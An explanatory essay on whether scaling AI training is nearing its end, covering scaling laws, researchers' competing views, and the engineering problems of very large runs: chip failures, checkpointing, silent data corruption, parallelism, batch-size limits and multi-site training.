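# Is the training of large AI models nearly finished, or does each order of magnitude bring new engineering problems?

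## How large models are trained and what "finished" could mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one. Training sets the network's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that its behaviour depends on. One training run occupies a cluster of specialised chips for weeks or months. AI companies have made much of their progress since about 2020 by training with more parameters, more text and more arithmetic. They measure this growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model.

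Some researchers and executives believe that the training of large models is nearly finished. Others, including people who have run large training jobs, hold that every tenfold increase in size breaks something that worked before, and that progress consists of finding and fixing these faults one after another. They disagree partly because they use "finished" to mean different things.

### Pretraining, post-training and reinforcement learning

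Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes passages from a very large body of data and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The error at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows, so it is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls. The average of these errors over text the model has not seen is its loss, and lower is better. The training software calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and an algorithm called the optimiser shifts all the parameters slightly in that direction. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model.

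A base model is an unreliable assistant because it continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question is sometimes another question. Post-training is everything developers do to the base model afterwards. Nick Joseph, then head of training at the AI company Anthropic, said on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in May 2024 that his team trained the model to predict the next word, and fine-tuning teams then adjusted it to act as people wanted. He estimated that pretraining took perhaps 99% of the compute in many cases.

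Reinforcement learning (RL) is the part of post-training that has grown most since then. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and now at his own company, Safe Superintelligence, explained how it works in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. Developers give the model a problem, and the model takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of actions or reasoning steps to produce a solution. A grader scores the solution, and the training algorithm applies that score to every step, so that the steps of a successful attempt become more likely next time. In this simple form, the model learns nothing until the attempt is over and only a little from each long attempt, so RL can use a lot of compute. Sutskever, repeating what people wrote on Twitter, said that companies now used more compute for RL than for pretraining. If that is right, the proportions that Joseph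 gave had reversed within eighteen months.

Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, explained why pretraining alone was not enough in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. Written text mostly records the end product of somebody's thinking, while the thinking itself stays in the writer's head. A model that is to work through a problem before answering therefore has to discover for itself how to do so, and RL gives it the means. (McGrew calls this stage "reasoning" and keeps "post-training" for the shaping of a model's personality. The wider sense of post-training, with RL included, is the one in use here.)

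### What the scaling law predicts

Two formulas connect the size of a pretraining run with its result. The cost of the run is approximately

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. To process one token, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out the corrections afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes two plus four operations.

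The other formula is a scaling law, an equation that researchers fit to the results of many smaller runs in order to predict larger ones:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, and E is the part of it that scaling can't remove, because text is never fully predictable. The term with N is the penalty for limited model size, and the term with D is the penalty for limited data. The exponents α and β determine how fast these penalties shrink as the model and dataset grow.

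Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this equation in 2022 to more than 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and then trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, according to their findings. Their published numbers contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading the colours of the dots in one of the original figures, and refitted the equation:

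L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original fit gave E as 1.6934 and the data exponent as 0.2849. These values implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20 and the DeepMind team's two other methods also gave about 20. The corrected fit agrees with 20. The discrepancy came from a small mistake in the fitting program, which averaged the errors instead of summing them, and the optimiser stopped before it found the best values.

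These coefficients describe one family of models and one collection of text from 2022, and they do not predict the loss of a model from 2026. The procedure for fitting them is still widely used, so *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) concentrates on it. *Ambiguous Fits* points out that the search for the best five coefficients begins from a grid of starting values whose limits and spacing are set by a rule of thumb.

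Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, so the equation gives C = 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. In the corrected fit, the best way to use more compute is to enlarge the model and the data at almost the same rate. Ten times the compute therefore means about 3.16 times (the square root of ten) as many parameters and 3.16 times as many tokens.

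| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for model size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss | Gain from the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 | – |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 5.9 × 10^26 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.025 | 0.021 | 1.863 | 0.023 |

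The first step lowers the loss by 0.053. On average, the smaller model is as uncertain about the next token as someone choosing among 7.2 equally likely options, and the larger one as someone choosing among 6.8. Each further step removes about a third of the remaining loss above E, so under the equation the gains keep shrinking but never reach zero.

The equation also has no variables except N and D, so it doesn't account for chips that fail, numbers that overflow, or a badly chosen learning rate (the size of the optimiser's corrections). It describes what a larger run yields if its engineers execute it as well as they executed the smaller ones. An earlier disagreement between scaling laws shows how much that condition matters. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a law that gave different advice from Hoffmann's on how to divide a budget between model size and data. *Evaluating the Robustness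 of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews the attempts to explain the difference. Porian and colleagues traced it to how Kaplan's team counted the computation in the network's last layer, the length of the warm-up period at the start of each run, and optimiser settings that needed retuning at each size. The last two are matters of execution. The review also finds that Hoffmann's 2022 guidance is robust to changes in the analysis.

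The prediction is also uncertain. For the same tenfold step, the original, faulty fit gives a gain of 0.067 instead of 0.053. The two fits' estimates of the floor, E, also differ by 0.12, which is more than the combined gain from the first two steps in the table. Any claim that models are near the bottom of the curve therefore relies on a number that researchers know only roughly.

### Four things people mean by "finished"

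"Finished" could mean that the recipe is settled, which is McGrew's view. He expects that someone looking back from 2035 will see three fundamental ideas behind the progress: language models that use the transformer (the network design behind nearly all of them), pretraining at scale, and reasoning. He expects no new idea as fundamental as these. In the same answer he calls the remaining refinement "extremely hard", so he thinks a settled recipe still leaves a great deal of unsolved engineering. His example is tool use. The o1-preview model could not use tools while it reasoned, and its successor o3 could. Everybody at OpenAI knew while training o1 that they wanted this, but it still took six months to build and release.

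Others mean that the inputs are running out. Sutskever told Patel that pretraining data is "very clearly finite", and that at some point developers will need a different kind of pretraining, more RL, or something else. Electricity, chips and money are inputs too, but people who say the inputs are running out usually mean data.

"Finished" can also mean that the gains no longer justify the cost. Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies loved scaling as a low-risk investment because more compute and data gave a better model. Now that the scale is so large, he doubts that another hundredfold increase would transform everything, and concludes that the field is returning to research, "just with big computers". His deeper concern is that models generalise far worse than people do. Readers took the interview to mean that scaling was over,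 but within days he clarified that current methods will keep improving models and will not stall, though "something important" will still be missing, according to a 28 November update to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). He is questioning how much scaling can achieve, not disputing the scaling law itself.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, goes further. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that scaling language models will not by itself lead to human-level AI. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports that on 1 April 2026 he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human level "complete BS". He argues that a system must be able to predict the consequences of its actions before it can act sensibly, and that predicting text does not teach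 this.

LeCun supports the argument with a calculation he presented to Annelies Gamble in *AI for the Real World*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye has around a million nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte per second. The child has therefore seen some 10^14 bytes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. The comparison counts raw bytes and leaves open how many of them are repetition, since one second of vision looks much like the next. LeCun grants that language models work well for coding and mathematics, where most of the reasoning is manipulating symbols. His objection is about where this approach can eventually lead, so a person could accept all of it and still expect the next tenfold larger training run to reach its predicted loss. He also has a stake in the question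 as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over a billion dollars to build the alternative, and Gamble's firm is among its investors.

The last meaning is that the goal is in sight. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* that "we are near the end of the exponential". By the end he means a "country of geniuses in a data center", which he thinks is 90% likely within ten years, rather than a slowdown. He describes models that have moved from the level of a bright school pupil to that of a university student and then to doctoral and professional work. He says pretraining is still giving gains, and he sees the same pattern as before in RL, where scores rise log-linearly, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same amount. He complains that the public has not noticed how near the end is.

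Amodei also believes the recipe is settled, and has since 2017, when he wrote an internal document titled "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It listed seven things that matter in training and dismissed most cleverness beyond them. Five are compute, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and an objective that can keep scaling. Even in a list this short, the other two, normalisation and conditioning, are there for stability. They keep the numbers inside the network within a workable range so that the compute "flows" without running into problems.

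### The case from people who run training

People who expect the problems to continue argue mostly from experience. In the 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei recalled that critics had argued at every stage of scaling that it could go no further. They said that models might master syntax but never meaning, then that they could write a sensible sentence but not a sensible paragraph, and later that the data would run out or that models could not reason. Each time, he said, researchers found a way around the obstacle or the next increase in scale removed it. He compared training to a chemical reaction with three ingredients, network size, data and training time. The reaction continues if all three grow together but stops if one runs short.

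He also said that models had at times appeared to level off because of numerical instability, and that they began improving again once engineers found what he called the right unblocker.

Joseph similarly told 80,000 Hours that with every increase in scale, many people declare that this one is the last that will help, and some time later a larger model proves much better. Part of his explanation is that scaling is hard and people often get things wrong the first time. More compute then fails to produce a better model, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the team has made a mistake or the method has reached a fundamental limit.

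When Joseph moved from robotics to code models at OpenAI, progress felt "shockingly easy" because hardly anybody had worked on the subject. By 2024 improvements were much harder to find, but far more people and compute were devoted to finding them, and he guessed that the overall rate of progress had stayed about the same. He named people and time as Anthropic's main bottlenecks at that point, ahead of compute and data. An idea has to be added to the code base and tested in a series of increasingly expensive experiments, and a complicated change could take months.

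This testimony has obvious weaknesses. Amodei and Joseph both work for a company whose value depends on continued scaling, while LeCun has the opposite interest because his company depends on scaling failing. They recall the objections that turned out wrong, and neither counts the ideas that failed for good. Amodei conceded that only induction supports the belief that the next two years will resemble the last ten, and that models could stop improving for a reason nobody understands. Still, the false endings carry some weight. They show that a flat curve alone does not establish a limit, and the engineers who had to find the fault were in a good position to know.

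### What an order of magnitude measures

Capability has no natural unit like degrees or metres. Amodei's sequence of school pupil, student and professional ranks levels of capability, but nobody can say whether the steps between them are equal. Statements about "the next order of magnitude" therefore depend heavily on what the speaker is counting.

A tenfold step is well defined when measured in training compute. In the example above, successive steps lower the loss by 0.053, 0.035 and 0.023. McGrew instead describes the step in terms of a model's intelligence, which he takes to be log-linear in compute. On that scale, each tenfold step adds an equal amount but costs far more than the one before. Both descriptions involve diminishing returns per dollar, but the gains shrink from step to step only in the first.

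Total loss cannot fall tenfold from 1.974, because the floor is about 1.82. Reducing only the part above the floor tenfold would take about 400,000 times as much compute under the corrected fit, or between five and six orders of magnitude. Orders of magnitude can also be counted in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. By that measure, a company can advance by a factor of ten partly through better methods, with a cluster that has grown much less than tenfold.

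The steps look more even when progress is measured by reliability. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told Patel in October 2025 that such work is a "march of nines". A system that succeeds 90% of the time has its first nine, 99% is the second and 99.9% the third, and each nine takes the same amount of work. His team got through two or three in his five years at Tesla. The self-driving project that is now Waymo gave him a faultless demonstration ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, and he thinks the job is still not done. Karpathy was talking about self-driving and production software, where a failure can injure somebody or leak private data, and not about training runs. But each nine is a tenfold cut in failures, so his remark also describes orders of magnitude that take equal work and have no final step.

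The length of task a model can finish depends closely on how reliable it is at each step. Suppose a model has the same small chance of a fatal error at every step and cannot recover from one. To finish a 100-step task half the time, its error rate can be no more than about 0.7% per step. For a 1,000-step task, the limit is about 0.07%. Under this assumption, a task ten times longer requires an error rate about ten times lower, or one more nine of reliability. Real models notice and repair some of their mistakes, so they may need less improvement than this in practice. This relationship also means that a model whose loss has barely changed can become useful for much longer tasks. Someone measuring loss can then correctly report almost no progress while someone measuring task length correctly reports rapid progress.

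### What would refute the view that problems keep coming

An engineering problem here means an obstacle that keeps an existing method from delivering its predicted gain at a new scale, and that a change in hardware, software, algorithm or data can remove. The view that every tenfold increase in compute brings such problems would be refuted if a developer completed one such increase on an unchanged system and got the predicted gain.

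"Unchanged" has to mean the same chip and network design, the same code, the same rules for setting the optimiser and the same data sources, with only the quantities increased. The run should also take about as long as the one before. Otherwise a company could avoid the difficulty of coordinating more chips by running its old cluster ten times longer, turning a three-month job into two and a half years. The developer also has to fix the prediction and its margin beforehand, because a gain of 0.055 in the worked example would meet the forecast of the corrected 2022 fit but miss that of the original.

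In practice nobody runs this experiment. McGrew points out that a large pretraining run already takes up a whole data centre for months, so the next one has to wait for a new data centre, which usually brings new chips. Companies also change their methods because better ones save money. A list of everything that changed between two generations of models is therefore weak evidence that the larger size required those changes. Useful evidence comes from cases in which engineers tried the old arrangement at the new size, saw it fail, and can say what they did about it. One tenfold step without any such failure would refute the claim that every step brings new problems, but it would take several to refute the weaker claim that most steps do.

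The view could also fail in the opposite direction. A step might fall short of its predicted gain no matter what engineers changed. That would be a limit rather than an engineering problem, but for a while it would look just like the botched runs Joseph describes. Someone who expects every plateau to end in a repair can always say the fault hasn't been found yet, unless they state in advance how long the search may take.

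## Running one training job on ten times as many chips

A developer who wants ten times the training compute within the same few months needs faster chips, more chips or both. With more chips, something in the cluster breaks more often, and the chips have to exchange more data at every step of training. The point at which each problem becomes serious can be roughly estimated with simple arithmetic, and since 2024 several companies have published the problems they ran into at that size.

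### How often a large job stops

Most large training runs are synchronous. Each chip works on its share of the data, and all the chips must combine their results before the next step begins, so a single chip failure stops the whole job. If each chip fails every m hours on average, a job on N chips stops every m/N hours on average.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most widely used AI chips). Over 54 days, the job had 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every 3.1 hours. That is only one interruption per GPU every 5.8 years, even counting faults in servers, networks and software. At the same rate per GPU, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 30 minutes, and a job on a million about every 3 minutes.

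The weak point of this extrapolation is m, which differs between clusters. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs, reports hardware problems almost every week. That is close to the Llama 3 rate, which would give one every 4.4 days. But *TrainMover* (2024) cites another figure from Meta, 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs, where the Llama 3 rate would give 49 hours. An estimate for a million GPUs could easily be several times too high or too low.

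Reliability also improves when engineers work on it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. The Llama 3 job had 3.8, at eight GPUs per server.

The causes of interruptions changed too. DatacenterDynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* attributes 148 of the 419 Llama 3 interruptions to faulty GPUs. In the later job, which had a lower failure rate, faulty GPU computation caused only 50 of 678, because Meta had fixed specific faults and learned to isolate faulty GPUs quickly. The most frequent cause was now the memory attached to the GPUs, with 155. Devices on the servers' internal connections, which had caused almost no trouble before, came next with 122, partly because of a bug in storage drive firmware.

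### Checkpoints and what they cost

The training software regularly saves a checkpoint so that a failure does not send the job back to the beginning. After a failure, every chip reloads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. Saving more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat.

Let δ be the time one save takes, τ the interval between saves and M the average time between failures. Saving uses a fraction δ/τ of the time. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, so repeated work uses a fraction τ/(2M). The total is smallest when

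τ = √(2δM)

and it then equals √(2δ/M). Engineers have long used this rule, the Young–Daly formula, on supercomputers. The table applies it to the Llama 3 failure rate, with saves that take one minute.

| GPUs | Time between failures | Best interval between saves | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 2.5 minutes | formula no longer valid |

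During Llama 3's training, more than 90% of elapsed time was spent on useful work, so the first row is about right. Using ten times as many chips multiplies the share of time lost by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. To hold that share steady, engineers would have to save checkpoints ten times faster.

The method stops working at a million GPUs. The formula is accurate only when failures are rare compared with the interval between saves, and at this scale failures happen about as often as saves. It also leaves out the time needed to restart. If a restart takes ten minutes and something fails every three minutes on average, a restart has about a 4% chance of finishing before the next failure, and the job spends nearly all its time restarting.

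ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has nearly eliminated the pause in training for each save. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each GPU copies its part of the model into its own server's ordinary memory and sends a second copy to another server in the cluster when the network would otherwise be idle. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, a conventional save stopped training for 13 seconds, while ByteDance's method stopped it for 0.02 seconds. ByteDance could then save after every step while slowing training by less than 0.9%, and a failure destroyed little more than one step's work.

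Because saving takes so little time, most of the lost time goes on finding the faulty machine and restarting. ByteDance keeps tested machines on standby, four for a job on 1,024 servers. When the fault is hard to locate, the system removes a whole group of servers, although usually only one or two are faulty, because searching for the exact ones would leave thousands of GPUs idle for longer.

Engineers also stop jobs on purpose. About 17% of the incidents that ByteDance recorded over three months were manual restarts to change code or data. On 16,384 GPUs, a new method of updating code in place cut such a restart from 768 seconds to 65. With all these measures, a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs reached up to 97% effective training time.

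### Continuing without the failed machines

Meta found that fast restarts were no longer enough at 100,000 GPUs. On 32,000, its usual method of restarting everything from a checkpoint gave 95% to 97% effective training time. Salpekar and colleagues measured the same method on 98,000 GPUs and found that a restart took up to ten minutes, even after heavy optimisation. Setting up the connections between GPUs took about 200 seconds, up from 17 on 16,000 GPUs. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a normal step. The researchers put the time between failures at 18 minutes, so a ten-minute restart would leave 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

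The old method thus failed at about three times the size, for reasons the engineers could measure. The 44% figure is less certain. At the failure rate Meta saw on 32,000 GPUs, a job on 100,000 would fail every 50 minutes, and at the Llama 3 rate it would fail every 30. With ten-minute restarts, effective training time would be 80% or 67%. The old method loses a lot of time at any of these rates, but the loss ranges from a fifth to more than half because the failure rate varies nearly threefold within Meta's own data.

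Meta's replacement divides the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a complete copy of the model. At the end of every step, the replicas add up their gradients, which are the lists of corrections that training calculates, one for each parameter. If a GPU fails, the other replicas wait 60 seconds and then continue without its replica. Once repaired, that replica copies the current model from a working one while the others run the next step. It adds zeros to the sum because it did no work on that step, but it receives the same total as the others and so ends the step with an identical model. Meta reports that this shortened the stall from ten minutes to three and raised effective training time from 44% to 80%.

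This fix required further engineering. Nvidia's standard communication software cannot add or remove members during a job, so Meta wrote its own for the traffic between replicas. Before the GPU cluster was ready, engineers simulated it on ordinary processors and found that the procedure for agreeing which replicas were healthy took 9 seconds at a scale of 100,000. They reduced this to 0.7 seconds. There is less evidence about the quality of the resulting model, because Meta tested this on 256 GPUs and extrapolated.

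*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes also giving each group of chips some of the other groups' data, so that if one group fails, the others can do its work within the same step. This needs two to three times as much computation. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, the method finished training 40% to 50% sooner than ordinary replication, but a developer would accept the extra computation only if restarts would otherwise waste even more.

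Google has gone further and removed the requirement that the groups stay in step. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) simulates clusters whose groups train separately and merge their models a piece at a time. The figures below are the share of the cluster's time spent on useful work. In the "lockstep, can shrink" column, the job can drop its broken section and continue on fewer chips, but every chip must pause during the change.

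| Simulated chips | Time between failures | Strict lockstep | Lockstep, can shrink | 8 separate groups | 16 separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 53 seconds | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

The simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year, almost six times as often as the Llama 3 rate, so its 150,000 chips have as many failures as nearly 900,000 of Meta's would. But it also assumes that a cluster can rearrange itself within tens of seconds, while Meta's restarts took ten minutes. The comparison between columns is therefore more reliable than any single figure. A cluster split into 16 groups loses about as much time as a lockstep cluster one-sixteenth its size, so splitting it postpones the problem by a little more than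 one order of magnitude.

### Silent data corruption

A damaged chip can also produce a wrong number without crashing or showing an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. It usually comes from hidden hardware defects that take effect only under certain conditions or after long use, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). In synchronous training the chips add up their gradients, so one wrong number enters the update of every copy of the model. Going back to a checkpoint helps only if the checkpoint predates the corruption.

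Numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Engineers traced them all to seven servers, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than ten million, and the engineers worked out which server had held them.

Testing the chips beforehand doesn't solve the problem. Wan and colleagues found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of cases at ByteDance. When other tests fail, engineers there replay a reduced version of the job on small groups of servers to find the faulty one. Suppose one of 24 servers, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. The engineers first form six groups of four consecutive numbers, and the group with servers 12 to 15 gives wrong results. They then regroup the servers so that numbers six apart are together, and the group with 1,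 7, 13 and 19 gives wrong results. Server 13 is the only one in both groups, so it is the faulty one. The method needs two replays however many servers there are, but it works only if a single server is faulty and the fault recurs during the test.

Watching the loss does not catch every fault either. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that some faults produce invalid numbers or a brief jump in loss, while others move the parameters permanently off course. In the 2025 study, parameters drifted this way while the loss stayed much the same. Altenbernd and colleagues look for suspicious updates and recompute the latest step when they find one, which worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

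Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that errors did lasting harm mainly in the part of the network that determines which earlier tokens matter to the current one, so their system calculates that part twice instead of protecting all calculations equally. This and two other safeguards together lengthened training by 1.65% to 6.76% on models of about a billion parameters or fewer. Meta's 2-trillion-parameter model was over a thousand times larger, and ByteDance's engineers report that corruption becomes more frequent and more damaging as jobs grow.

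### How to divide a model among chips

The parameters of the largest Llama 3 model take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and each of Meta's GPUs had 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers therefore have to divide the model, as well as the data, among GPUs. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to do so.

In data parallelism, each group of chips has a complete copy of the model and processes different text. The groups add up their gradients after every step, and each group receives about two numbers per parameter, however many groups there are.

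Tensor parallelism splits each layer of the network across chips. A layer consists mainly of large tables of numbers, called matrices. Each chip multiplies its slice of a matrix and exchanges partial results with the others before the next layer can start. These exchanges happen in every layer, so they need the fastest connections available.

In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass their results along like an assembly line. The chips at the far end are idle until the first results reach them. With P stages and the data cut into k pieces, the idle share is (P − 1)/(P − 1 + k). With 16 stages, chips are idle 48% of the time if the data is cut into 16 pieces, but only 19% if it is cut into 64. Newer schedules can fill nearly all of this idle time, but they use more memory.

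Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Different chips hold different experts, and each token goes to the chips that hold its experts.

Large jobs combine these methods. *Llama 3.1* records settings that Pavan Balaji of Meta presented at a 2024 supercomputing conference. Each layer of Llama 3 was divided among 8 GPUs and the layers were arranged in 16 stages, so one copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs, and 16,384 GPUs held 128 copies. When Meta went from 8,192 GPUs to 16,384 with the same amount of text per step, each GPU's speed fell from 430 trillion operations per second to 400. Some loss is expected, because each copy then has half as much text to keep its pipeline full.

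A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs does not fit in one building. Salpekar and colleagues report that a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. Meta therefore keeps each replica of the model inside one building and sends only the gradients between buildings.

Every way of dividing the work among more chips eventually makes the pieces too small. An H100, the GPU that Meta used for Llama 3, can perform about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory. If the matrices on a chip are much smaller than 900 by 900, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. To keep more chips busy, developers have to enlarge the model or process more text at once.

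### Why larger batches stop helping

A batch is the text that all the chips process between two updates of the model. The simplest way to use ten times as many chips is to make the batch ten times larger, which works up to a point. Each batch is a sample, and its gradient estimates the change to the model that would reduce the loss on all text. A larger sample gives a more accurate estimate, which lets the optimiser make a bigger correction. Once the estimate is accurate enough, adding more text to the batch hardly changes it.

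McCandlish and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the effect with this formula:

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

Here B is the batch size, ΔL the reduction in loss from one update, ΔL_max the reduction that an infinitely large batch would give, and B_noise a measure of how much gradients vary from one sample to another. Doubling the batch increases the gain from an update by 83% if B is a tenth of B_noise, but by only 5% if B is ten times B_noise. The benefit starts to fade around B = B_noise, which is called the critical batch size. McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula by training models on many tasks with a wide range of batch sizes. The critical size ranged from 20 data points to more than 10 million, and the measured noise predicted it to within about an order of magnitude.

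The critical batch size grows as a model improves, since finding the remaining errors takes a larger sample. Developers can therefore enlarge the batch during a run. Llama 3's training began with 4 million tokens per batch, moved to 8 million early on and reached 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens. Meta says it started small for stability and increased the batch size for efficiency.

Updates must run one after another because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced. A run on 100 trillion tokens in batches of 64 million needs 1.56 million updates. These would take 90 days at 5 seconds each, and almost a year at the 20 seconds per update that Meta reports for its large jobs.

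At 20 training tokens per parameter, such a model would have 5 trillion parameters and need about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. To finish each update in 5 seconds, the developer would need about 960,000 GPUs running as fast as those that trained Llama 3. If 64 million tokens is already the critical batch size, another million GPUs could speed up training only by shortening each update.

The next tenfold increase in compute leaves less time for each update. Under the scaling law, the run needs 3.16 times as many tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of compute, or 1.47-fold per order of magnitude. The run then needs 3.4 million updates, and each can take at most 2.3 seconds if the run is to finish in the same 90 days. Results from the Chinese company DeepSeek suggest that the batch can grow faster, roughly with the cube root of compute. In that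 case, each update can take up to 3.4 seconds.

### Limits on moving data

Adding chips cannot shorten an update indefinitely. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider a neural network with two matrix multiplications per layer, which must run one after another, first forward through the layers and then back. They estimate that each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication delays between chips, no matter how many chips share it. With 100 layers, an update requires 400 multiplications in sequence, which take at least 3.6 milliseconds.

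This floor limits how large a training run can be. About 2.2 billion such updates fit in ninety days. With 4 million tokens in each update, the run processes 8.6 × 10^15 tokens, enough to train a model of 4.3 × 10^14 parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, that takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. On these assumptions, no number of H100s could complete a larger run in three months.

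Efficiency would fall long before that. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used a computer search to find the best combination of the four ways to divide a model, and estimated how large a training run could get before GPUs fell below 80% of the speed one can sustain alone. For ordinary models on H100s, the limit was about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, because data cannot move between servers fast enough. For mixture-of-experts models, it was 7 × 10^28 FLOP. Training compute was growing 4.2-fold a year when they wrote, and at that rate they expected developers to reach 10^28 FLOP in about three years, around 2027.

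They trust the result only to within one or two orders of magnitude. The maximum depends on the square of the batch size and of the training time, so doubling either one quadruples it. Several assumptions are generous, such as that no chip ever fails and that tokens spread perfectly evenly among the experts. The assumption about batches matters most. When they replaced the sixth root with DeepSeek's faster growth, the point at which efficiency falls rose by about five orders of magnitude, from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. They consider that figure "rather optimistic", and say that researchers have given the question little attention considering its importance.

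Newer chips don't automatically raise the limit. In the same calculation, the limit for the A100, the generation before the H100, was 3 × 10^28 FLOP, slightly higher than for the H100. A server of H100s computes about three times as fast as a server of A100s but has only twice the network capacity, so its chips wait longer for data.

Better connections make a larger difference. NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, joined the eight GPUs within an H100 server, and slower links joined the servers. If NVLink joined every GPU in the cluster, training would stay efficient up to 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Cutting delays tenfold, without changing the connections, would raise the limit to 10^29 FLOP, and both improvements together would raise it to 5 × 10^31. Nvidia has since extended NVLink to 72 GPUs in its GB200 NVL72 system, which is still far from a whole cluster.

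The limit at 10^28 FLOP thus fits the definition of an engineering problem, since a known kind of hardware would raise it. Going far beyond 10^31 would require changes to the training method, such as much larger batches or networks with fewer, wider layers, and nobody knows whether those would train equally well. Money may run out first, since a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

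### Training across several sites

A developer who cannot fit or power enough chips in one place can spread a run over several sites, but the links between distant sites are much slower than those inside a data centre. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, has the sites exchange data only once every H training steps, which cuts total traffic by a factor of H. Between exchanges, each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the text. At each exchange, the software subtracts each site's new parameters from the old shared ones and averages the differences. A second optimiser treats this average as a gradient and updates the shared model, from which all the sites continue.

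The remaining traffic still comes all at once, every H steps. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. The sites still have to wait for one another, so a failure at one can stop them all. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the version simulated for the failure figures above, a central program merges whatever fragments have arrived and does not wait for missing sites. A site that fails rejoins later with a fresh copy of the parameters.

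Removing the wait for slower chips can make the model worse. Decoupled DiLoCo trained a 2-billion-parameter model on a mixture of two generations of Google's own chips, the slowest of which ran 18% behind the fastest. When the central program waited for all eight groups of chips, useful work fell to 84%. When it waited for only one, no time was lost, but the model's average score on image tasks dropped from 37.6 to 25.7. When it waited briefly for slower groups, for no longer than the network had time to spare, useful work stayed at 100% and the score rose to 37.0.

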